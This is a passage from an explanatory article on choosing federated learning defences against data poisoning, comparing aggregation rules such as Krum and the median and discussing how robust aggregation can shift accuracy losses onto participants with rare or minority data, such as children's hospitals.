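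The decision should use both comparisons. Comparing the defended model with a matched clean model that has no defence measures how much accuracy the defence loses, and comparing it with an undefended poisoned model measures how much loss the defence prevents. The formula for H weights the two by the chance of poisoning. The carmaker should also compare defences with each other. In the same test with three attackers, the median reached 94.78%, and it had lowered accuracy by less than a point without an attack, so Krum's 11-point loss brought no extra benefit. The choice could differ for another attack. Against the stealthy attack in Al-Masri's experiment, the median was 49.2% accurate, 19 points worse than plain averaging, so a defence can also lower accuracy during an attack.

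An average accuracy loss also hides how the loss is distributed across groups. If a 3-point loss falls entirely on a group that makes up 5% of inputs, accuracy for that group drops by 60 points. Robust aggregation rules tend to concentrate losses this way because they ignore updates that look unusual. *Fairness in Federated Learning* (2025) argues that robustness defences "are not neutral", and warns that projects can undervalue or exclude participants with rare or minority data. Where participants earn rewards for useful updates, the scheme may penalise honest people whose data are unusual.

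The same people can also lose most from having no defence, since a subpopulation attack like the one by Jagielski and colleagues can target such a group. Either choice can harm them, and overall accuracy won't show which is worse. Only 4% of the defences reviewed in *Decoding FL Defenses* came with results for individual participants. A consortium of hospitals could easily do better by giving each hospital its own accuracy with and without the defence, so that the children's hospitals can see how much accuracy they give up to protect everyone.
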